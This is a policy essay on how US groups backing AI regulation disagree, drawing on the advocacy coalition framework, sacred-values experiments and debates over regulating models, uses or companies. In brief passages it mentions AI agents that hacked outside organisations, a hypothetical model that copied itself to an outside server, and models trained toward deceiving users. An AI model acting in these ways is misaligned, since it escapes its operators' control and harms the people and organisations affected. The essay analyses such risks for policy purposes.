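# Disagreements among supporters of AI regulation: which can be bargained over and which touch core commitments

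## The groups that support AI regulation and the layers of their beliefs

AI regulation is the laws and official rules on how companies and public bodies may build and use artificial intelligence. Many kinds of organisation in the United States want more of it, including research institutes that fear humans will lose control of advanced systems, civil-rights coalitions, trade unions, parents' groups, consumer advocates and churches. In the autumn of 2026, while the Senate was still working on a national framework, these organisations were lobbying Congress, often together. But they disagree about what a law should target and how large a system should be before extra duties apply. They also disagree about whether a company should need permission before it builds or releases a system, whether it may publish the system's inner workings for anyone to copy, and which harms lawmakers should deal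 with first.

Some disagreements among supporters of AI regulation can be settled by bargaining, with one side accepting a smaller number or conceding one clause in return for another. Others involve a commitment that a group will not trade, because giving it up would defeat the purpose of its campaign. Telling them apart requires knowing who the groups are, what they ask for, and how their demands follow from their more general beliefs.

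### Models, developers and deployers

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. The model's behaviour depends on numbers inside the function called weights, often many billions of them. A program sets the weights during training, rather than a person writing them by hand. It feeds examples to the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model or change it.

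A developer is the company or person that trains a model. A deployer uses the model on other people, as a bank does when it screens loan applications or a hospital does when it sorts patients. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is when it trains a model and offers it to the public through ChatGPT. The distinction matters to lawmakers because either one can cause harm. A bank may use a sound model carelessly and turn away qualified applicants. A developer may release a model that gives competent help with a biological weapon, and banks and hospitals can't undo that by using the model carefully.

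### The groups and their demands

Catastrophic-risk groups work mainly on mass-casualty harm and on loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Two of these groups, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, signed a letter of 16 September 2026 to the Senate's leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), another signatory, published. The twenty organisations that signed it wrote that the most advanced systems already pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked Congress to let the government, not the companies, set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, and to require independent audits of models. They said federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed.

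Present-harm groups start from damage that people already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance or the loss of a job. The largest such coalition is the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which brings together more than 240 national organisations. In July 2026, its *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) called for mandatory bias testing, privacy protections, strong enforcement and a law that codifies disparate impact liability. Under that doctrine, a company can be liable for a practice that falls harder on a protected group, such as women or Black applicants, even if nobody intended it. Three weeks later, in *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026), the coalition complained of a missed opportunity in the Senate and asked for transparency from companies "building and using AI", which covers both developers and deployers.

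Civil-liberties groups overlap with this camp but worry about the state as well as companies, since a government can use AI to watch people or restrict what they say. In 2026, Check My Ads, an online-advertising watchdog, published a letter opposing the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models. Some 130 organisations signed it, including Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies. The signatories wrote that they did not oppose AI or a national approach, but that Congress should offer far stronger protections before overriding state laws.

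Trade unions want rules for the workplace. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the American Federation of Teachers signed an April 2026 letter posted on the website of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to organised labour. They too asked for federal legislation that would be "a floor, not a ceiling", arguing that a rigid law would soon leave workers exposed to new tools and practices. Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed the letter.

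Consumer and child-safety groups tend to treat AI as a product that companies should have to make safe before selling it. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, which advises parents about media and technology, all signed the September letter to the Senate. Public Citizen's counsel J.B. Branch had called the draft federal bill "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in the group's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*.

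Religious and conservative critics of AI companies object most to machines that replace family, friendship and worship, and to the power of a few firms over all three. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank on marriage and family life, signed both the letter to the Senate and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Congress of Christian Leaders also signed the declaration. Its individual supporters include Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Steve Bannon, former chief strategist to President Trump. Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, signed it too.

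### What the groups share

The declaration is the broadest statement these groups have produced together. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced it for the Future of Life Institute as the joint work of faith groups, conservative media figures, unions and progressive organisations. Its signatories want independent oversight of highly autonomous systems, "not industry self-regulation". They also want developers and deployers to be legally liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, and companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thinking. The September letter rests on the same two convictions, that companies should have duties a court or an agency can enforce and that they should not write those duties themselves.

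Agreement at this level leaves much unsettled. The Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for giving people control over their data, signed the declaration with a note that supported its vision but expected some provisions on liability and competition to "need elaboration as we translate principles into actionable policy". Catastrophic-risk, consumer, child-safety and conservative organisations signed the September letter, but no union or major civil-rights coalition did. Unions did sign the declaration. The Leadership Conference is not listed among the organisations supporting either text, although it wants binding law as much as any of them. Absence from a list is weak evidence of disagreement, since an organisation may not have been invited or had time to sign. Still, the Leadership Conference's absence is consistent with a difference in content, because bias testing and disparate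 impact liability, which are central to its programme, are not among the Senate letter's minimum demands.

Smaller joint efforts are easier to assemble. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from both sides of politics had asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security. Groups can support publication without agreeing on what the framework should contain.

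### Public support for regulation

The groups can all claim to speak for a majority. In October 2026 the University of Southern California polled 2,980 Americans, and 76% said the government does too little to regulate AI. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, found this view among 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 73% of daily AI users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a similar question in February and March and found 65% overall, but only 53% among Republicans. The two surveys differ in method, so the gap between them is poor evidence of a trend. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is better evidence because the same pollster measured the change. It found that 66% wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points from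 December 2025.

Distrust of self-regulation is just as widespread. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of respondents supported mandatory disclosure of safety-test results, and 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. When asked about rules drafted by the industry, 43% said they were designed mainly to benefit the companies and 9% said they were designed mainly to protect the public. According to Pew Research Center figures reported by The Next Web (2026), 67% of Americans have little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, while 59% doubt that companies could develop it responsibly. Many people therefore want the government to act but doubt that it will do so well, which may help explain why respondents to Navigator Research's survey most trusted independent experts outside both government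 and industry.

These numbers are weak evidence about the disputes between the groups. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults said they would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, but the pollsters did not ask which rules. Polls that ask about specific programmes find majority support for nearly all of them. *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (Voss, 2026), which reports polling for the Leadership Conference, found strong majorities for steps against bias in hiring, housing and lending. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group focused on advanced AI, found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Sponsors choose the questions, and respondents can support both programmes without saying which should come first, a choice that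 a legislator with room for only one bill has to make.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on either, but they differ sharply on how much priority to give environmental harm and competition with other countries.

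### Three layers of belief

In the 1980s Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith began to develop the advocacy coalition framework, a theory of policymaking in which people who share beliefs coordinate over years to change policy. Scholars still apply and revise it, most recently in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, edited by Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025). The unit of study is the policy subsystem, which includes all the people and organisations that try to influence policy on one topic in one territory, such as AI in the United States. People can process only a limited amount of information, so they simplify the world through a hierarchy of beliefs and filter new evidence through it (Weible and Nohrstedt 2012). The hierarchy has three layers.

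Deep core beliefs are the general values and worldviews a person holds across all policy areas, such as the relative weight of liberty and equality or the proper reach of the state. They hardly ever change. A Christian signatory of the declaration may hold that humans must stay in charge of machines because humans have a unique dignity. That signatory will bring the same belief in human dignity to a debate on medicine or war.

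Policy core beliefs are basic commitments within one policy area. They concern whose welfare counts most, how serious a problem is and what causes it, and how far the state should intervene. In AI policy, one such belief is that the greatest danger comes from the most capable systems, including those companies have yet to build. A rival belief is that it comes from ordinary software that already helps decide who gets a job or a flat. Evidence can change policy core beliefs, but usually slowly.

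Secondary beliefs are about policy instruments, details and particular facts. One example is a belief about whether a developer should report a serious incident within three days or two weeks. An organisation can change its position on this after one meeting with an engineer without changing what it stands for.

Within the middle layer, Sabatier and Weible, in *The advocacy coalition framework* (2007), singled out "policy core policy preferences". These are concrete positions that bear on the subsystem as a whole, that everyone involved notices, and that have divided them for some time. Hardly anybody campaigns against a general commitment such as protecting people from discrimination, but people do take sides on a concrete position such as requiring companies to test hiring software for bias before using it. Sabatier and Weible thought that policy core policy preferences might bind a coalition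 together more firmly than anything else. The demand that the government, not the companies, set safety standards comes close to the definition, and it unites most of the groups described above. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is more divisive. The declaration's signatories want to prohibit its development until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Many of the same organisations signed the September letter to the Senate, which left out the ban.

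### One topic in two layers

The framework grew out of studies of long-established policy areas, and AI is a young one. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2023), in *Agenda-setting in nascent policy subsystems*, followed the German debate on AI from November 2017 to November 2019 through newspapers, parliament and a government consultation. Participants stressed somewhat different issues and policy instruments in each venue, and the debates converged only gradually.

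In new policy areas, the layers of belief may not line up. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, surveyed organisations in three new Swiss debates: 22 on fracking, 47 on food waste and 37 on resistance to antibiotics. Each organisation rated general priorities, such as environmental protection or market competitiveness, and specific policy instruments. The researchers grouped the organisations by their priorities, then again by their preferred instruments. The two groupings would have matched if instrument preferences followed from priorities, but they matched poorly. On fracking, six green and left-wing organisations stood apart in their priorities, while four quite different ones stood apart on instruments because they opposed a ban. Organisations also coordinated across groups, in several cases more than within them.

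The samples are small, and Swiss politics is unusually consensual. Ingold and colleagues also concede that such results depend partly on where a researcher draws the line between core and secondary beliefs. That caveat matters as much as the finding for AI, because the groups themselves may draw the line in different places.

Allies do not need to share a layer of belief to act together. Open letters in 2023 made the rift between researchers on present and on long-term AI risks more public. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2021 paper about that rift, had proposed "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people back the same measure for different reasons and leave those differences unresolved. Its candidates included rules on military AI and measures to protect public debate from manipulation.

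The same clause can belong to different layers for different groups, as a compute threshold shows. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and under a compute threshold legal duties begin only above a certain amount. A catastrophic-risk group uses the number as a rough measure of how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model is likely to be. If engineers find a better measure, the group can adopt it without losing anything, so the threshold is a secondary matter. A civil-rights group may be more concerned with a program that ranks job applicants, which can keep thousands of people out of work even if it needs a tiny fraction of the computation used for the largest models. If the threshold decides which systems the law covers at all, the program is exempt, and accepting the clause means accepting a law that addresses mass casualties but not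 discrimination. For the civil-rights group, that is a policy core matter. If the bill's sponsor offered to halve the threshold, the catastrophic-risk group would have something to negotiate over, but the hiring program would still be exempt.

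## How to tell a negotiable dispute from a core one

A group's position on a clause does not reveal how firmly the group holds it. As with the compute threshold, a clause can be a detail to one organisation and a core matter to another. Four questions help to tell such cases apart:

1. Would agreement on the facts end the dispute?
2. Can the parties divide the matter or phase it in?
3. Will the group accept a gain elsewhere in return?
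4. Has the group given way on this before without losing members or allies?

A yes to any of the four questions suggests a way to settle the dispute. If all four answers are no, the dispute probably touches a policy core belief.

### How stable core beliefs are

The advocacy coalition framework, a theory that sorts beliefs into layers, predicts that a coalition will give up secondary beliefs before it admits weaknesses in its policy core beliefs. Weible and Nohrstedt list this among the theory's main hypotheses in *The advocacy coalition framework*. A related hypothesis is that when policy core beliefs are in dispute, the line-up of allies and opponents stays fairly stable for about a decade. If both hypotheses were reliable, an observer could tell which layer a belief belongs to by watching what a group gives up first.

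The evidence for the theory is mixed. Some members stay in their coalitions for years and others defect, according to studies cited by Weible and Nohrstedt, including *Explaining Change in Policy Subsystems* (Jenkins-Smith, St. Clair and Woods, 1991). They also cite Larsen and colleagues (2006), who found that opposing coalitions learned from each other on secondary matters, as the theory predicts, but also on policy core matters, which it does not predict. *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) catalogued 161 applications of the theory from 2007 to 2014 alone. Yet the political scientist Keith Dowding, in another chapter called *The advocacy coalition framework*, argues that most of its hypotheses are fairly trivial and that little evidence confirms them.

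An analyst who labels as "core" whatever a group refuses to give up is also arguing in a circle, because the prediction that the group won't give it up cannot fail. The label needs some independent support. Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues (2014), in *Belief System Continuity and Change in Policy Advocacy Coalitions*, considered taking the content of core beliefs from the cultural theory of Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, which classifies people by how closely they identify with a group and how far they accept binding social rules. The four questions rely instead on how a group argues and behaves. Each draws on a different kind of evidence, so the label is better supported when several answers agree.

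### Would agreement on the facts end the dispute?

One test is whether either side would still object if both had the same answer to the factual point they are arguing over. For example, two groups might disagree about whether outside auditors can detect dangerous abilities in a model before its release, and a careful trial might then show that they can. If the sceptical group drops its objection, the dispute was about facts. If it replies that private auditors should never hold such power, its objection did not depend on the trial's result.

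In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2019) asked 2,666 US residents whether they would support paying kidney donors. Such payment is illegal in the United States, where several thousand people a year die because they cannot find a donor. Each respondent compared one possible payment system with the present system five times, supposing a different increase in transplants each time. About 21% opposed payment however large the increase, and 46% supported it at every level. About 18% moved from opposition to support once the increase was large enough. Better estimates of the increase could therefore change the minds of only this last group.

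Respondents risk nothing by saying no to a survey question, so the researchers added a choice with money at stake. Respondents could gain or lose money by letting the researchers donate to a foundation that favours paying donors. Most of those who had opposed payment at every level stood by their answer, but 21.4% agreed to the donation, compared with 42.9% of everyone else.

People may also call a position absolute before they have thought of the hard cases. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, read 50 students a list of 13 acts, such as felling an entire old-growth forest or testing cosmetics on baby rabbits. The students said in 57% of their answers that no benefit could justify the act. The interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that might. They could do so for about half of these refusals, but they withdrew only about 10% of them.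 A counterexample is therefore unlikely to win over many opponents, even when they admit it is a good one.

Even a purely factual dispute can last for years. Weible and Nohrstedt hypothesize that rival coalitions learn from each other most readily when the conflict is moderate, when a prestigious professional forum brings their experts together, and when the problem has accepted theory and quantitative data. When conflict is fierce, they focus on rebuttal. Claims about AI systems that nobody has built yet have little such data behind them. Groups that disagree over these claims can still bargain, for instance by agreeing on a rule that tightens or lapses as evidence comes in.

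### Can the parties divide the matter or phase it in?

Whether a dispute is negotiable depends on whether the group thinks part of its demand is worth having. Amounts and dates are easy to divide. If one side wants companies to report incidents within three days and the other within two weeks, they can settle on one week. A legislature can phase a duty in by applying it to the largest companies first, or let it expire after five years unless lawmakers renew it. Some questions that seem to be yes-or-no can also be divided. For example, a law can let private citizens sue over some injuries and leave the rest to a public prosecutor.

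People who hold a value as absolute often deny that quantity matters, saying, for example, that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. Yet in two further experiments, Baron and Leshner found that fewer people treated a value as absolute when the harm was small or unlikely. An offer that reduces the harm a group objects to may therefore succeed even when the group's statements suggest it would fail. But the participants were filling in questionnaires and had no organisation to answer to, and an advocacy group that has campaigned on an absolute claim will find it harder to back down.

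A concession gains support only if it addresses what the other side objects to. Elías and colleagues varied the payment to organ donors between $30,000 and $100,000, and neither the amount nor the choice between cash and other compensation affected support. But support was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid instead of a public agency, mainly because respondents thought it unfair that getting an organ should depend on the patient's money. A negotiator could therefore have gained much more support by changing who paid than by cutting the payment by two-thirds, which would have gained none. Similarly, halving a compute threshold would not satisfy a civil-rights group that objects to what the law covers.

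### Will the group accept a gain elsewhere in return?

Politicians often settle disputes by trading across issues, which political scientists call logrolling. Each side gives way on an issue it cares about less to get what it wants on one it cares about more. This can leave both sides better off than splitting the difference on every issue.

Groups A and B disagree about two provisions of a bill. Group A values getting its way on provision 1 at 8 points and on provision 2 at 2 points. For group B the values are reversed. Meeting halfway on both provisions would give each group 5 points, while a trade in which A writes provision 1 and B writes provision 2 would give each group 8.

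| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| No bill | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway on both provisions | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Trade | 8 + 0 = 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 |

The trade would give each group 3 points more than the halfway deal, but it fails if either group refuses any package in which it loses its less-valued provision. If A refuses, the trade would fail even if A valued provision 1 at 80 points instead of 8. A's score of 2 for provision 2 was therefore misleading. Any score would imply that enough of something else could make up for losing the provision, but A treats keeping it as a condition of any deal.

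In a real dispute the scores aren't known in advance, but researchers can estimate them. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) does this for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In the spring of 2022, the researchers surveyed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis about peace agreements with eight components, including settlements, water rights and access to holy sites. Each component either changed or stayed as it was, which allows 2⁸ = 256 packages. Each respondent ranked eight packages and then placed the status quo among them. From these rankings, the researchers estimated each component's average value to each population, then added up the values for every package.

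Israelis and Palestinians had opposing preferences on most individual components, but both populations preferred 55 of the 256 packages to the status quo. The package with the highest joint gain combined Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, the change Israelis wanted most, with free movement, open access to holy sites and a release of prisoners. It left settlements, the capitals and military control unchanged.

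These results show that trades can exist even when each issue looks hopeless on its own, but some people may still reject them. The calculation assumes that respondents are willing to weigh one component against another, and averages hide those who aren't. A quarter of the Israelis preferred the status quo to every package they saw.

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They identified those who held a disputed matter as a sacred value, meaning they rejected any trade-off over it, however great the benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46% said Jews could never give up part of the Land of Israel. The rest opposed giving up land but did not rule it out in every circumstance.

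The researchers then randomly assigned respondents to read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with students, the first version proposed two states and required Palestinians to recognise the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel. The second added a payment from Israel of a billion dollars a year for ten years. The third replaced the money with Israel's recognition of the Palestinians' right to a state of their own and an apology for the wrongs done to them.

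The money reduced opposition among people who did not hold the matter sacred, as an economist would expect, but it increased anger and support for violent resistance among those who did. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on this second group, roughly halving the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust at the deal. Respondents did not think the concession made peace more likely to work, so practical benefits do not explain its effect.

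*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment that helps to explain why the kind of offer matters. In it, 228 participants read about a hospital director facing a hard decision. In one version, he had to choose between a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy and spending $1 million on other hospital needs. This is a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against money. In the other version, he had one liver and two dying boys, which is a tragic trade-off between two sacred values. Long deliberation lowered average outrage at the director from 4.37 to 3.18 on a 7-point scale when he was choosing between the boys, but raised it from 3.23 to 4.48 when the choice involved money. In the money version, even a director who saved the boy drew more outrage if he had taken a long time to decide.

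Outsiders cannot easily guess which offers will offend. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about buying and selling things such as votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians were hardly bothered.

Lobbying over AI is very different from war and transplant surgery, and the participants in these experiments answered for themselves, not for an organisation. Still, the results suggest that a group's refusal means little until someone has offered a gain that the group values in the same way as what it would lose. If a senator offers a civil-rights group a research grant to stop demanding bias tests, the group will probably refuse, and it may become harder to deal with. If the senator offers stronger privacy enforcement instead, the group faces a hard choice between two of its own commitments,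 and it might accept. Its refusal of the grant is therefore weak evidence about how it would answer the second offer.

The wording of a trade-off can matter as much as its content. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. That makes some apparently core disputes negotiable, but the settlement may be fragile if members later decide that their leaders traded the principle away.

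### Has the group given way before without losing members or allies?

A group's conduct is harder to fake than its statements. If a group accepted a weaker version of a clause, still endorsed the bill, and kept its members, donors and partners, the clause was probably secondary for it. If several member organisations resigned in protest, the clause was core for at least some of them. The concessions made during bargaining over two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, can be examined in this way.

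The advocacy coalition framework distinguishes purposive groups, which people join for a cause, from material groups, which serve their members' economic interests. Weible and Nohrstedt state the hypothesis that leaders of purposive groups are more constrained in the positions they can take. A trade association can justify a deal to its members by the money it will save them, but a group that exists to prevent human extinction or racial discrimination has no comparable way to justify a loss. Most organisations that campaign for AI regulation are purposive. If the hypothesis is right, then when one of them concedes a point without losing members, that is especially strong evidence that the point was negotiable.

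A past concession may also reflect weakness. A group that faces certain defeat will take what it can get, and may later try to win back the rest. Similarly, Baron and Leshner say that individuals who discover they have acted against one of their values may regret the act and keep the value. Before treating a concession as evidence that a dispute is negotiable, an observer should ask what would have happened if the group had refused, and whether it later tried to undo the deal.

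### Bluffs and divided organisations

A group can strengthen its bargaining position by calling a demand non-negotiable, and it gives up little by doing so. Baron and Leshner note that negotiators often make false claims of absolute values as a ploy, though they do not think such claims are always posturing. A group can also mislead in the opposite way, by presenting a core demand as a technical correction so that it can stay in the negotiations. The best check is whether the group sacrifices something it values to hold its position. An organisation that gives up a bill it otherwise wants, or a large donation, over one clause is probably sincere about that clause.

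Leaders and members may differ too. Cavatorta and colleagues recount that Ehud Barak, then Israel's prime minister, was reportedly willing to withdraw from the Golan Heights in talks with Syria in late 1999, but drew back because he needed time to prepare the public. The Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat reportedly said at Camp David that he had no mandate to compromise on East Jerusalem. A leader may claim to lack public support for a compromise because it is true or because the claim wins concessions, and the other side can seldom tell which. For *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod interviewed leaders in the conflict and surveyed the public to compare the two.

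Advocacy coalitions have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A large coalition such as the Leadership Conference may include some members who would happily trade away a clause and others who would leave the coalition over it. Its staff may know a bill's details far better than the board that has to approve a deal. Any answer to the four questions therefore applies to a particular organisation at a particular time, and a coalition's public letter may not be enough to establish it.

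### Agreement for different reasons

Groups can sometimes leave a core dispute unresolved and still pass a law together. In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea that *Bridging the Gap* later applied to AI. Sunstein described how judges with incompatible theories of law decide cases together by agreeing on a result, and perhaps on a narrow reason for it, while staying silent about their deeper principles. Outside courts, one person may want to protect an endangered species out of a duty to nature and another because the species might yield a medicine, and both can support the same law.

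Such an agreement differs from a trade because neither side has to give anything up. It holds as long as both sides have reason to want the same action in the cases that arise, and officials can apply the rule without asking what it is for. An imaginary law might require AI companies to report serious incidents to an agency. A catastrophic-risk group could support it to learn of models that evade their operators' control, and a civil-rights group could support it to learn of systems that discriminate. The groups do not have to agree on which danger is greater.

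The agreement becomes harder to maintain when the agency has to define "serious". One company reports that its model copied itself to an outside server and harmed nobody. Another reports that its software wrongly rejected a thousand loan applications, most of them from Black customers. If the agency can investigate only one, it must decide which incident is more serious, and the groups' reasons lead to opposite answers. A clause stating the law's purpose would cause this conflict earlier, because the drafters would have to give a reason, which both groups had been careful to avoid. The groups could instead reserve half of all investigations for each kind of incident, which would prevent the conflict until the agency's budget shrank or one kind became far more common than the other.

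## Regulating models or regulating uses

Lawmakers who want to regulate AI must decide what triggers a legal duty. A use-based rule imposes duties when someone applies AI to a sensitive purpose, such as hiring or lending, regardless of the underlying technology. A model-based rule imposes them when a company develops or releases a certain kind of model, regardless of what its customers later do with it. Most model-based proposals concern general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. Supporters of regulation disagree about which kind of rule matters more, largely because they are concerned about different harms.

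### A hiring tool that discriminates

Suppose an employer buys software that reads CVs and passes the most promising ones to a recruiter. A thousand men and a thousand women apply. The software passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women, so the pass rate is 18% for women and 30% for men, a ratio of 0.6. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

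A rejected applicant can't calculate this ratio, because she knows only her own result, but an employer that keeps records can. The employer can also stop using the software, change the cut-off score or have a recruiter read the rejected CVs, but it usually can't tell why the software favours men. The vendor that built the software is better placed to find out, because it knows which past hiring decisions the software was trained on and can compare results across many employers. It can also retrain the software. If the vendor started from a general-purpose model, part of the cause may be the text that model was trained on. The model's developer never sees the applicants, but it can test whether the model scores the same CV differently under a man's name and a woman's, and it can correct the model for every customer at once.

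In hiring, a use-based rule applies to the employer and the vendor, while a model-based rule applies to the model's developer, if the supply chain includes one. Some hiring programs are simple statistical formulas fitted to a company's own records, and a law that covered only general-purpose models would not apply to anyone who makes or uses them.

### A model that helps someone make a weapon

Suppose a small company runs a chatbot on a general-purpose model it rents from another firm, and the chatbot gives someone competent advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. The company can read the conversations and block some requests, but it doesn't know what the model has learned and may have no staff who would recognise a dangerous answer. The model's developer can test the model before release, remove hazardous texts from the training data and train the model to refuse. As long as the model runs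 on the developer's own computers, the developer can also watch for suspicious accounts.

Use-based rules already cover the user, since making a biological weapon is a crime, but another offence is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder. Such rules could cover the small company if lawmakers had listed its product as a high-risk use, but a general chatbot has no single purpose to list. A purely use-based law is likely to miss the developer, who is best able to prevent the harm.

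### The case for regulating uses

The best argument for use-based rules is that harm depends on context. The same model can write wedding speeches and rank job applicants. Nobody can measure discrimination in hiring without knowing who applied, what the job requires and what the employer did with the ranking. With the same software, the ratio between two groups' selection rates might be 0.6 at one company and 0.95 at another that sets a different cut-off. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable models, objecting that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

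Existing regulators also know their sectors. An employment regulator can judge whether an employer has a lawful reason for using a test that fewer women pass, and a banking supervisor can demand loan records and understand them. A new AI authority would need years to learn the same things. Because a use-based rule applies to whatever software an employer buys, lawmakers don't have to rewrite it each time the technology changes.

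Critics reply that such rules can cover far too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, examined HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to a job, a loan or another important service. They argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They also doubt that legislators can list a technology's risky uses in advance while people are still finding uses for it.

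The Texas example is more an argument for better drafting than against regulating uses, since a legislature can limit a law to tools that strongly affect the final decision. The weapon case is a more serious problem for regulating uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that training may give a model a tendency to deceive people, which its users will seldom be able to detect. Sometimes the users are the people it would deceive, so placing a duty on them makes little sense.

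### The case for regulating models

A flaw in a general-purpose model can spread to many products. If a hundred vendors build hiring tools on the same biased model and each sells to fifty employers, the flaw reaches 5,000 employers. The developer could help all of them by correcting the model once, whereas under purely use-based rules each vendor or employer would have to discover the problem separately.

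Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, argued that companies further down the supply chain usually cannot see the training data or know what the developer's tests missed. Some flaws, such as stereotyped output or a tendency to reproduce private information, come from the developer's choices and persist however a customer adapts the model. They wrote that developers without duties of their own could profit from products far down the supply chain while avoiding responsibility for them.

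Some dangers also arise before a company has sold anything. A model may be stolen, or it may cause damage while its developer is still testing it. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Union was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had hacked outside organisations. No employer or bank had put the agents to a high-risk use, so a rule on such uses would not have applied.

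Yet even model-based rules may not cover these incidents. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place AI on the European market, and a model that escapes from a test may not be on any market yet. Lawyers dispute how far the act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

Another weakness is that a model's properties don't determine how dangerous it is. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with two models. One is a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology, and the other is much weaker but has some of that knowledge. Each might look acceptable alone, but together they create a serious risk. A model's abilities also depend on the software around it and on how long it can reason before answering. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that rules based on the scale of a model's initial training become less effective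 as companies find other ways to improve performance.

### Regulating the company instead

In a joint paper, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a third option, entity-based regulation, in which duties would begin when a company reaches a certain size or level of activity. Their illustrative text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

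The duties could then extend to everything risky the company does, including how it guards secret algorithms, vets its employees and uses models it never sells. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare two existing industries. Regulators can assess drugs one at a time because a drug maker's later actions seldom make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. They supervise banks as a whole because a bank's failings can quickly make a safe financial product risky. AI companies are more like banks because they constantly modify their models and the systems around them.

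In the weapon case, this approach applies to the developer before release. It also avoids the tedious legal question of whether an altered model counts as new, which arises if a developer must publish a safety report for every new model. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in any of its systems. The same duty could cover agents that escape during testing, whether or not they are on the market.

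A company might try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. For example, a developer that spends $1.6 billion could set up four that spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one. They add that the manoeuvre would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier.

If a dangerous ability that costs $2 billion to develop this year costs $50 million a few years later, many developers below the spending threshold could offer it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for these cheaper systems. They maintain that the largest developers would still need special supervision, because new kinds of risk would appear there first, and they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

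Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal deliberately excludes the hiring tool, along with other narrow systems such as software that processes insurance claims. A vendor that spends $20 million a year on CV software would be far below their threshold. For a civil-rights group, entity-based regulation therefore has the same gap as a compute threshold. A catastrophic-risk group can treat the choice between regulating models and regulating companies as secondary, since either rule covers the developers it worries about. Ball and Ramakrishnan have published differing views on how far liability law should apply to these developers, but they could still agree on the trigger.

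### How the European Union came to regulate both

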